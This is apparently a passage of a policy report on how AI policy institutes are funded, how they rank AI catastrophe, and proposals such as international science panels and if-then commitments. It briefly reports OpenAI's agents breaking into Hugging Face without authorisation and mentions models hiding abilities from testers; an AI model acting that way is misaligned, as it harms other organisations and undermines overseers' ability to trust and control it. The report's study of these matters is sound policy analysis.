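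It is unclear how much the leading companies want regulation that protects them from competitors. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", while Sam Altman of OpenAI favoured it. Most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared that companies would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One interviewee, an economist, said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

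Moskovitz told *Politico* that he would put any return from Anthropic back into philanthropy. He reportedly moved the stake to charity in 2025. Such a transfer would stop him from profiting personally, but his philanthropy would still have more to spend if Anthropic's value rose. Levine called the idea that money motivated Open Philanthropy or its grantees "misguided". The grants offer some support for his view, because an investor who cared only about Anthropic's value would have little reason to fund people who warn that its products might cause human extinction.

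Future donations may depend more heavily on AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) relays a Semafor interview with Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving. Berger expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, the equivalent of four or five Gates Foundations, if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. The figure is a projection from Coefficient Giving's own model and covers giving to every cause, of which policy institutes would receive only a small part.

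Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on their share prices. When OpenAI needed outsiders to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, one of the two organisations it brought in was Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If more scrutiny relies on money of this kind, it will be plentiful while the companies prosper but could shrink after a serious accident or a strict new law, just when officials most need advice. Foundations can reduce the problem by selling the shares early and investing elsewhere, though donors who still work at the companies may be slower to sell.

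In September 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made the same accusation against organisations that warn about the harms of AI.

### What companies pay for

AI companies also give directly to policy institutes, usually in much smaller amounts. In August 2026 OpenAI chose 14 projects to share $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) lists the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), the Progressive Policy Institute, the Tax Foundation and the Nuclear Threat Initiative among the recipients. Other recipients are in Europe, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea. The conservative AEI and the liberal Urban Institute will jointly study disruption to American jobs, and the Progressive Policy Institute will design a system of benefits attached to people.

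The average award is about $71,000 in cash, probably too little to employ a researcher for a year. An award of that size cannot create a programme like CSET and is unlikely to sway an institute as large as AEI, but it could affect which subjects researchers choose. OpenAI asked for proposals on the economic and social effects of AI and on ways to deal with the disruption. A scholar who answers that call assumes that the technology will arrive and that society must adapt, and will probably not spend the time studying whether OpenAI should build its next model. The credits also make recipients slightly dependent on OpenAI, because they are only useful for work with its products.

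OpenAI's earlier gift to Carnegie was also very small compared with what Open Philanthropy gave RAND. But companies have other ways to influence what experts discuss, and two studies have tried to map them.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 to learn how companies might cause regulatory capture, which they define as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. They showed each expert a table of possible methods and asked which mattered most.

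| Method | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |

Agenda-setting included holding workshops for officials on which risks deserve attention, and claiming that regulation would cause the United States to lose a race with China. One think tank executive said that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. Holden Karnofsky used the same policy as an example in his work at Carnegie, which shows how such an idea can spread.

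Interviewees thought that companies influenced academic research by funding laboratories and supplying computing power that universities could not afford. The former congressional staffer added that companies can support people whose sincere beliefs already suit them, "rather than paying them to change their view". This selection effect applies to companies as well as foundations. Three interviewees thought that the same could happen in think tanks.

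Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small and not random, and the number of experts who mentioned a method of influence does not measure how well it works. The study also covered only companies, so it did not examine the kind of donor whose influence worried RAND's critics. Open Philanthropy, a donor of that kind, gave to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, where Wei and colleagues did the work with money from gifts to RAND. This is not a sign that anyone interfered with the study.

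The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* (2026) describes a study by researchers in Edinburgh, Dublin, Delft and Pittsburgh. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news stories from around four events: the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases, and among the most common were attempts to control the public narrative, usually by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

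News stories are a poor measure of how often something happens. Journalists are more likely to report a quarrel over lobbying than a dull meeting at which officials ignored a lobbyist. Coverage of four big events also leaves out the quiet months when officials do much of the drafting. The researchers say they cannot show that attempts at capture cause citizens to lose influence.

The companies in both studies mostly wanted fewer rules, whereas critics in *Politico* mainly feared that donors would push Congress towards licences that protect the leading companies. An institute funded by both an AI company and a foundation worried about catastrophe may therefore face pressure in opposite directions.

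### When the MacArthur Foundation left

If funding decides what scholars study, a field should change when its largest funder leaves, and nuclear policy offers a test. According to *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022), private donors gave roughly $47 million a year to nuclear work between 2014 and 2020, and the MacArthur Foundation provided about $15 million of that, nearly a third. In early 2021 the foundation told grantees that it was leaving and spent a final $30 million over three years to soften the effect.

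The foundation said its board saw no way to meet its 2015 goal of ending the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. That reason had little to do with any one institute's work. There may have been internal reasons too. John Palfrey had become president in 2019, and Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme, left in 2020 to run another funder, the Ploughshares Fund. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, was puzzled that the board did not choose a more realistic goal instead.

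Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* (2021) reports that MacArthur provided $400,000 of the annual budget of $1.6 million at Kimball's organisation. John Tierney, director of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told supporters that the centre had lost its largest grant, worth $335,000 a year. Both organisations kept working on the same subject and asked other donors for help. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that Tierney later described his centre as "very stable". Rachel Bronson of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* found MacArthur's departure disruptive.

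The fullest account is the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). Evaluators interviewed 68 people for it between December 2022 and July 2024. Ten organisations that the foundation considered essential to the field had received $12.8 million in flexible support. All ten tried to raise money elsewhere, and nearly half found at least some. Most worried about whether they could carry on as before. A few grantees in another part of the programme said that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

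These findings fit the hiring effect best, since established people mostly stayed and kept their views, while some newcomers lost their place. But organisations that exist to reduce nuclear danger could hardly have switched to another subject, which a broad institute can do more easily. The evaluation's findings concern organisations more than careers, so they don't show how many nuclear scholars moved to AI or any other field. Toma had predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", but she was writing with a grant from a philanthropic fund and urging other donors to step in.

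MacArthur's last grants are better evidence that funding can change what gets studied. The foundation, which had a separate climate change programme, gave five organisations $3.1 million to study the security risks of nuclear power as a climate solution. It gave another five $4.3 million to challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence. Work on both subjects followed, though some recipients had probably wanted to do it already. The grants had less effect on conclusions. The evaluators found that deterrence theory had not fundamentally changed and that opinions about it were more polarised than ever.

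New donors also replaced part of MacArthur's funding. Longview Philanthropy, which is close to effective altruism, expected to give about $10 million a year, so Toma estimated the eventual gap at only about $5 million. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made nuclear policy seem urgent again, and Carnegie kept its large nuclear programme with support from Longview, Founders Pledge and others. But Toma told donors that they had a rare opportunity to make the field "more oriented towards global catastrophic risks", so institutes that turned to them to replace MacArthur's money had a reason to describe their work in those terms.

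If Coefficient Giving left AI policy, the effect would depend on the institute. Carnegie could probably pay for a few AI scholars from other sources if its president wanted to keep them. CSET would have to shrink quickly or find another large donor, because it has relied on one donor far more than the Arms Control Association ever relied on MacArthur. RAND would keep its federal contracts but lose much of the money that lets its president start work no agency has requested. The most likely replacements for Coefficient Giving are people who became rich from AI companies, and they may not want the same questions studied.

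## Why do some institutes give AI catastrophe little weight?

RAND built a division partly around AI, and Carnegie hired a handful of AI specialists. Studying only institutes like these would make the shift toward AI look more widespread than it was, because it would leave out those that considered AI catastrophe and ranked it low.

### Counting the papers

The AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), made the broadest attempt to count what institutes publish. AI Index (2021) collected policy papers on AI from 2019 and 2020 by prominent organisations with a presence in the United States. The main text gives the number of organisations as 42, while the appendix gives it as 36 but lists 42. They include RAND, Carnegie, CSET and most of the large Washington institutes, along with civil society groups and six companies. To be included, a paper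 only had to address a specific policy issue and make clear recommendations, so a blog post could count as much as a year-long study.

The researchers recorded each paper's main focus as its primary topic and anything it touched on briefly as a secondary topic. They used 17 topics, each with a list of keywords. The most common topics were innovation and technology, international affairs and security, and industry and regulation.

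These categories show almost nothing about catastrophic risk because none of their keywords refers to catastrophe or extinction. A paper on losing control of AI would probably have gone under "privacy, safety and security", whose keywords include human control but also consumer protection, encryption and European data protection law. One on AI-designed viruses might have gone under health, and one on accidental war under international affairs, alongside trade and humanitarian aid. The list of organisations also left out groups that campaign mainly on catastrophic risk, such as the Future of Life Institute.

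Later editions tracked 55 organisations, four of them government agencies. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) found 273 papers in 2020 and 210 in 2021, when privacy, safety and security was the leading topic. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) found 284 in 2022, more than three times as many as in 2018. Industry and regulation was the leading topic that year with 107 papers, followed by innovation and technology (90) and government administration (82). Privacy, safety and security fell to fourth with 59. The topic figures add up to more than 284, so a paper could evidently have more than one primary topic.

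This count ends a month after the release of ChatGPT, so it cannot show how institutes responded to the alarm of 2023. No newer count has turned up. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts witnesses at congressional hearings on AI instead of papers, with 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. In the Congress that began in 2025, 37% of the witnesses came from industry and 38% from a mixed group that includes civil society and non-profits, where most policy institutes presumably belong. Between 2017 and 2025, general AI governance drew 113 witnesses and national security 74. The report has no category for catastrophe either, so the only way to find out how institutes rank it is to look at them one by one.

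### Six institutes compared

| Institute | Leading frame | Main home of its AI work | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Competition with China and military use, with catastrophe a serious second theme | Technology and National Security Program | Defence companies, government offices, foundations including Open Philanthropy |
| CSIS | Competition with China, especially over chips | Wadhwani AI Center | Companies, governments, foundations, individuals |
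| Council on Foreign Relations | Competition with China and economic security | Fellows in several programmes | Members, gifts, endowment |
| Brookings | Jobs, fairness and regulation | Several research programmes | Foundations, individuals, companies |
| AI Now | Present harms and corporate power | The whole institute | Foundations only |
| Tony Blair Institute (London) | Growth and better public services | Technology policy teams | Larry Ellison's foundation, fees from governments |

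Of the six, CNAS has done the most to treat catastrophe as a subject in its own right. Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers wrote its primer, *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), because they thought a confused debate over how to define and rank severe AI hazards was making it hard for officials to see what the hazards meant for national security. Two months later, CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) examined warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons from the heads of AI companies and Vice President Kamala Harris.

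Even at CNAS, concern about catastrophe often stems from rivalry with China. In Foreign Affairs (2023), CNAS researchers warned that Beijing's haste had invited disaster before and could do so again with AI. Two months later, CNAS's *Sharper* (2023), a digest of its experts' work, included questions about whether there should be an international AI watchdog, how to regulate the most advanced models, and whether America could win the AI race.

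CSIS has concentrated on the AI race. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI strategist, became known there for his analyses of the October 2022 chip export controls. His centre at CSIS has also proposed ways for governments' AI safety institutes to work together. The Council on Foreign Relations has published essays on AI catastrophe in its magazine, *Foreign Affairs*, but many were by people who work elsewhere. The Council's own task force on economic security subtitled its 2025 report *Winning the Race for Tomorrow's Technologies*.

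Brookings spreads its AI work across economics, regulation and social policy. By 2019, its scholars were publishing on biased algorithms and on which jobs AI might affect. Brookings' *Contributors List* shows that Arnold Ventures, Phil Knight, the LEGO Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation each gave at least $2 million in the second half of 2025. Amazon and Google's charitable arm each gave between $500,000 and $999,999. None of the named donors of $1 million or more is known mainly for concern about AI catastrophe, though two other donors at that level were anonymous. The list doesn't separate money for AI from other funding, so it can't show that these donors shaped Brookings' priorities.

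The Tony Blair Institute advises governments and wants them to adopt AI quickly. Its largest donor is the foundation of Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle sells cloud computing to governments. Yet in June 2023 Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel to study and test advanced AI. The institute is evidently worried about dangerous models as well as enthusiastic about growth, though it does much more work on growth.

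The AI Now Institute is the clearest case of a different priority. It began at New York University in 2017 and describes its targets as commercial surveillance, the concentration of power in a few companies, and the lack of public accountability. It has been independent since mid-2022 and takes no corporate money. Most of its grants fund its general work rather than named projects. Its leaders therefore have the kind of freedom that Matheny had with discretionary gifts at RAND, and they have used it to focus on these issues rather than AI catastrophe.

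### Three stories about AI

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) try to explain how such priorities affect policy by comparing three texts: a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the danger of superintelligence, the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works with marginalised communities. In their view, each camp treats the future of AI as more fixed than it is and so narrows the choices that governments consider. Those who expect catastrophe want centralised control, enthusiasts reject regulation, and some critics focused on present harms regard reform as futile.

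Oldenburg and Papyshev base broad claims about three camps on one text each, which is thin evidence. Their charge of futility doesn't fit their own example, the Distributed AI Research Institute, which believes that people can reshape AI or refuse it. It doesn't fit AI Now either, since the Federal Trade Commission invited that institute's leaders to advise it in 2021. The three camps also leave out the typical foreign policy institute, which ranks competition with China first but doesn't share Andreessen's faith that technology can solve every material problem. But Oldenburg and Papyshev are right that how an institute ranks dangers affects which remedies it chooses. For example, an institute worried about corporate power will distrust licences for AI developers.

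### Doubts about the forecasts

A sceptical research director may accept that an AI catastrophe is possible but think that nobody can estimate its probability well enough to plan a budget around it. There are no past cases to count, and people who have tried to forecast the danger disagree widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among forecasters with strong records was 0.38%, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap. A war over Taiwan is also uncertain, but analysts can base their estimates partly on things they can count, such as ships.

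People who fear catastrophe answer that uncertainty is a reason to study a danger, and that defence institutes studied nuclear war between great powers for decades with no past case to learn from. When the possible loss is enormous, even a small probability can justify a research programme. But this argument alone would also justify a programme on any frightening story that no one can refute, so it needs some evidence that the danger is real.

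In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without authorisation and harmed the company, so sceptics can no longer dismiss loss of control as purely hypothetical. The break-in is much weaker evidence about the probability of extinction, because attacking one company is a long way from killing everyone. The two groups of forecasters disagreed mainly about that further step, and the break-in did not settle their disagreement.

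### Harms that are already here

The case for putting present harms first is that they are easier to study and that attention is limited. A researcher can find someone jailed because of a faulty facial recognition match, establish what went wrong and propose a remedy, but no one can do that for harm from a future superintelligence. Critics of the Horizon fellowships have warned that catastrophic risk could use up Congress's limited attention, and journalists and foundations have limits too. Companies may also prefer to discuss the distant danger, because it makes their products sound powerful and requires them to change little today.

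In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of AI Now argue that AI companies and AI safety groups have abandoned the strict limits on acceptable risk that engineers follow when building nuclear plants and weapons systems. These companies and groups use vaguer standards instead, and justify them by pointing to an arms race and speculative existential risks. On this view, talk of catastrophe may make military AI less safe. The argument is stronger against people who cite the arms race as a reason for haste than against the many believers in catastrophic risk who want stricter tests for every powerful model.

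Those who prioritise catastrophic risk also say that their work need not compete with work on present harms. Disclosure, outside testing and incident reports can reveal a biased model as well as a dangerous one. The laws of 2025 mostly support this view. In May the United States enacted the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes. By then President Trump had revoked the federal reporting rule for the most powerful models. California enacted laws on companion chatbots, sexual deepfakes and labels for AI-generated content within about two weeks of SB 53. Stanford HAI notes that Colorado postponed its law against algorithmic discrimination to mid-2026, but legislators wanted time to revise it, and there is no sign that concern about catastrophe caused the delay.

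Attention to loss of control could crowd out hearings, news coverage and grants on present harms, as well as laws. The alarming incidents of 2026 probably drew more hearings, coverage and grants towards loss of control, so the fear of displacement may have more basis now than in 2025. The case for studying present harms is as strong as before, because the incidents did not make those harms less real or less well documented.

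### The American lead

Some institutes accept that advanced AI is dangerous but oppose strict rules for it. They argue that if the United States slows its developers down, China may build the same systems first and with less care. The 2023 CNAS article strengthens this argument, perhaps unintentionally, because if China's government is especially prone to technological disasters, an American lead itself protects against them. Andreessen also argues that technology is the only unlimited source of growth, so delay deprives people of its benefits.

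Richard Danzig gave the oldest reply in this debate, that being ahead is not the same as being safe. If a system escapes its developer's control, the first country it threatens is the one that built it, whoever is second in the race. CNAS offers its own way around the conflict between staying ahead and staying safe in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), whose subtitle presents managing AI risks as a way to "drive American leadership".

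OpenAI's pauses in training in 2026 weaken the claim that safety measures slow a country down, because better controls might have saved the time lost. But the pauses don't show whether China would also slow down if Washington imposed strict rules. Institutes that rank competition first were mostly worried that it wouldn't, and that worry remains reasonable.

### Who could do the work

Some institutes give AI catastrophe little weight because they lack the expertise to study it. An institute staffed mostly by former diplomats and regional experts has little to add on whether a model is hiding its abilities from testers. If it publishes on the subject anyway, it may repeat what developers or a few specialist groups have told it. It may make good use of a limited budget by hiring another expert on Iran and leaving AI catastrophe to others.

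AI Now complicates this explanation because it employs a chief AI scientist, Khlaaf, and a senior research scientist but still puts present harms first. Technical staff make work on catastrophe possible, but having them does not determine whether an institute wants to do it. Believers in catastrophic risk also point out that much of the work is not technical. It includes deciding who is liable for an accident, what one government should tell another about it, and how to prevent a false alarm from starting a war. Diplomats and lawyers know more about those questions than machine-learning researchers do.

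An institute can also draw on another organisation's expertise. The Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, held meetings with the Future of Life Institute on how AI affects biosecurity, cyber operations and nuclear weapons. The resulting report, *Converging Risks*, treats AI as something that changes dangers the federation already knew about. That makes it easier for an older organisation to take up the subject without replacing its staff, but a partner with strong views also helps to decide which questions get asked.

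The incidents of 2026 made technical staff more necessary, but they are no easier to find. Reconstructing what hundreds of agents did inside another company's systems takes people who can read the records. A general institute that lacks such people has more reason to hire some than it did in 2023, but it still has good reason not to claim expertise it doesn't have.

### After the change of government

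On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's executive order, Trump signed another called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". In February the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries had endorsed at the Paris summit. In Washington, "AI safety" now sounded like the previous government's policy, so institutes that wanted officials to listen had a reason to use other terms.

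Two government bodies that test AI models dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Both continued to test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the British institute said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The safety work most closely related to catastrophe therefore survived the change better than work on the issues that concerned AI Now.

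CNAS made a similar shift between two reports that share an author, Caleb Withers. The June 2024 primer has "catastrophes" in its subtitle. The November 2025 report still starts from the danger, but it presents managing the risks as a way to secure American leadership.

CNAS has also replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of one of its AI projects. The announcement for *AI Catastrophic Risks and National Security*, a CNAS panel discussion on 18 July 2024, places it in the "AI Safety and Stability project". The project's web page is now called *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, though its address still contains the word "safety". CNAS gives no date for the new name, so the change could have come before Trump took office. The page still lists the primer on catastrophes and the reports on biological risk, nuclear stability and ways to govern advanced chips, so CNAS seems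 to have changed how it presents this work more than what the work is about.

Institutes that study discrimination or misinformation faced a harder adjustment. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration supported testing frontier models for national security risks, but told the government's standards agency to remove misinformation and diversity from its guidance on managing AI risk. Khlaaf and West had already framed their criticism of military AI as a defence of national security. They may have been adapting to the new government, but Khlaaf's background is in the safety of critical systems, so the framing could equally have come from her own work.

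The larger change was in what an institute could usefully ask of the federal government. In 2023 CNAS could ask how Washington should regulate the most advanced models and expect officials to be working on an answer. By December 2025 Trump had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An institute that wanted binding rules for frontier developers now had better prospects in Sacramento or Brussels, where CNAS, CSIS and the Council on Foreign Relations have fewer connections than in Washington.

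## What international institutions and rules for AI have they proposed?

Since 2023, policy institutes have proposed several international institutions and rules for AI, mostly adapted from arrangements states already use for climate change, disease and hazardous research.

### A climate panel for AI

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summarises climate research for governments. On 19 October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, called for a counterpart for AI in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023). Eight days later Carnegie published Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues' *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (2023). Of its seven signatories, Cuéllar and Matheny ran the policy research organisations Carnegie and RAND, Suleyman and Dario Amodei ran AI companies, and Eric Schmidt had run Google.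 The others were Ian Bremmer, who heads the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Philip Zelikow, a historian who directed the 9/11 Commission.

They wanted a panel of experts from around the world to report regularly on what AI systems could do, how fast they were improving and what dangers followed. The panel would help develop measures of progress where none had been agreed. It would make no rules, and it would protect companies' secrets so that developers felt safe sharing detailed information. These terms suited the signatories from industry, and Matheny was then a trustee of Amodei's company, Anthropic. But without the developers' data, the panel would know little about the newest models.

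The proposed panel is less like the IPCC than the comparison suggests. Representatives of 195 governments approve each IPCC summary line by line, which is slow but makes the findings hard for them to disown later. Suleyman and his co-signatories, who wanted to keep politics out, copied the IPCC's task of summarising evidence but left out the approval procedure that gives its summaries political weight. They also left open who would pay for the panel and how to win broad international support.

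The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, rejected the IPCC as a model for AI altogether. CEI's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* calls the climate panel's reports "supposedly authoritative". Before it appeared, Rishi Sunak had announced at the close of the Bletchley summit that like-minded governments would set up an advisory panel modelled on the IPCC.

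The summit produced the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. An interim edition came out in May 2024. The report's advisory panel had representatives from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, but Britain had set the procedures and given Bengio full editorial control. The report covered only the risks of general-purpose AI. Ireland's representative recorded a dissent, calling its tone "excessively negative".

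### One report or two

In July 2024 Carnegie and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on future international assessments of AI's risks. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) concluded that no single body could do everything governments needed. A report that satisfies most of the world has to cover economic benefits and access to the technology as well as danger, and governments take years to agree on one. But a report on the newest models has to appear every year, and its writers must use research that has not been peer reviewed and data that companies keep private.

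They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments helping to write it. Independent scientists would produce a narrow one on advanced AI at least once a year, and the UN could draw on it without having to accept its conclusions.

For the UN report, Pouget and colleagues compared three existing bodies. The IPCC has the strongest government support, but a full cycle takes five to seven years, and critics have accused it of understating dangers to reach a compromise. The UN's biodiversity panel lets governments help choose the questions, and accepts indigenous knowledge and unreviewed reports as evidence. On the UN's committee on atomic radiation, scientists write the reports, while governments supply data and comment on drafts but don't approve them. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would suit AI badly, because radiation science is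 fairly stable and the committee has only 31 member countries.

They found no ideal host for the yearly report. The OECD publishes technical reports reliably, but its 38 members are mostly wealthy countries, and China could not easily join as an equal. The network of government AI safety institutes had the closest links to developers but even fewer members. The International Science Council, which represents scientific bodies worldwide, was more inclusive but depended on funding for individual projects.

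A post on the OECD's AI website, *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, said the two-report plan offered "the beginnings of a solution".

### What the UN created

The UN secretary-general announced an advisory body on AI in October 2023, the day before Carnegie published the seven signatories' proposal. According to The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025), that body recommended a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. Member states included both in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. Costa Rica and Spain then led difficult negotiations over the terms, and the UN created the panel by resolution in August 2025.

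The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) describes a panel of 40 scientists from 37 countries. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, they serve three-year terms independently of any government or company. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, which released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first global dialogue in Geneva.

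| Project | Subject | Who controls the text | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 proposal | AI safety and security | Independent experts | Regular |
| 2024 paper, UN report | Wide range of risks and benefits | Scientists and governments together | Every few years |
| 2024 paper, separate report | Risks of advanced AI | Independent scientists | At least yearly |
| International AI Safety Report | Risks of general-purpose AI | The chair, with an international advisory panel | Interim in 2024, full editions in 2025 and 2026 |
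| UN panel | Seven areas, from AI science to child safety | Independent experts | Preliminary in 2026, fuller report due in 2027 |

There are now two reports, as Pouget and colleagues had hoped, but the UN chose a scientist-led design, which they had advised against. They had warned that it might dilute the discussion of AI's dangers without gaining the political support that comes from involving governments.

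The first half of that warning looks partly right. In the preliminary report, catastrophic risk is only one of several concerns, alongside sexual deepfakes, flattering chatbots linked to several deaths, the neglect of most of the world's languages, and the concentration of computing power. The United States has 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. But the panel also found few methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as warning that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

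The panel was able to report within a year of the resolution that created it because it avoided line-by-line approval. Ressa said that it included only findings with broad scientific agreement, which should make them harder to attack. But governments can still ignore the findings with little political consequence, because none of them had to approve the text.

Bengio has a role in both reports, so they share people as Pouget and colleagues recommended. This also creates a risk they identified, that governments that felt excluded from the British-led report may reject both if the UN report comes to be seen as its second edition.

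### If-then commitments

When a scientific panel reports that a model is dangerous, someone still has to decide how to respond. At Carnegie, Holden Karnofsky argued in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) for making that decision in advance. An if-then commitment requires protections or a pause if a model has a particular dangerous capability. Companies could adopt these commitments themselves, or regulators could impose them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an early example, was loosely modelled on the American government's biosafety levels, which require stricter laboratory containment for more dangerous organisms.

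Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He imagines a malicious person who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model crosses the line if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

The ideal test would compare groups with and without the model, as RAND did, but ask novices to make and release a real weapon instead of only planning an attack. Nobody can do that safely, so researchers could ask both groups to do similar laboratory work with a harmless organism, though this is still slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play the part of the AI in an online chat, note which questions mattered most, and turn those questions into a quick automated test.

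Most developers in 2024 used even simpler tests, such as biology exam questions. A model that fails an easy test is unlikely to manage the real task. Passing is much weaker evidence that it can, so Karnofsky suggested that protections should begin when a model nears the threshold, before anyone is certain it has crossed it. Testers also have to try hard to get the best performance from a model, because a model that fails with a clumsy prompt may succeed with a better one.

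Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the dangerous advice. Outside testers can check this by trying to break the safeguards. The developer must also store the model's weights so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal them, since anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not release the model or even keep it.

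Such a rule is appealing because people who disagree about the danger can all accept it. Someone who expects the capability next year can expect protections then, and someone who thinks it will never arrive can expect the rule to require only some tests. In a follow-up for Carnegie, Karnofsky (2024) considered which other capabilities should trigger protections.

### Who judges, and what if a rival refuses?

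The developer usually designs the tests, runs them and decides whether its own product has failed. Karnofsky proposed outside audits and more scrutiny by company boards, and thought that governments would eventually have to regulate developers more strictly than they would regulate themselves. He did not expect companies to keep voluntary promises when they had a large commercial opportunity.

A promise also binds only those who make it. If careful developers stop and a careless one continues, the careless one may build the dangerous model first. Karnofsky proposed an "escape clause" that lets a company abandon its commitments when someone who does not follow them is close to building a more capable model. This makes the promise more realistic but weakens it in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

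*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, makes a different objection. It imagines the limits a cautious person might have set in 2020, such as a pause if an AI appeared to deceive people, and argues that developers should pause now because models have already met or nearly met them. This conclusion is too quick, because people learn which warning signs matter, and a rough guess from 2020 may have been a bad rule. But the objection identifies a real weakness, since a commitment never takes effect if developers revise the limit each time a model approaches it.

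OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks of this kind before Karnofsky's primer appeared. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments to set limits on severe risk and, in the extreme, not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) quotes their promise to be open about how they carried out these commitments, with an exception for sensitive commercial information that leaves outsiders less able to judge them.

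In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Karnofsky had joined the company to work on the revised policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This exception is broader than Karnofsky's, which applied only when the competitor had rejected such commitments.

OpenAI's record is more mixed. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "critical" for hacking, the top level on its scale. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter controls, much as an if-then commitment requires. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, and two days later it began releasing the model while reserving the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Under the rules Karnofsky had quoted in 2024,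 OpenAI could release a model only if safeguards brought its risk down to "medium", two levels below "critical". OpenAI had since rewritten those rules, so it broke no current promise, but the example shows that the effect of such commitments depends heavily on who may change them.

California's SB 53 makes such promises harder to ignore by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, though developers can choose most of the contents and revise them. Karnofsky had thought the practices might be ready for regulation in two years at the earliest, but Governor Newsom signed the law after one year.

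### A treaty in stages

A treaty could bind developers in every country that joined it, which would reduce the fear that a rival will carry on. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) outlined one in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), an institute in Waterloo, Ontario.

In a framework convention, states first agree on general aims and a procedure, then settle the difficult obligations in separate agreements called protocols. The UN climate convention of 1992 is the best-known example. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) argue that this may be the most workable form of treaty for AI, provided the convention itself contains firm obligations on subjects where states already agree.

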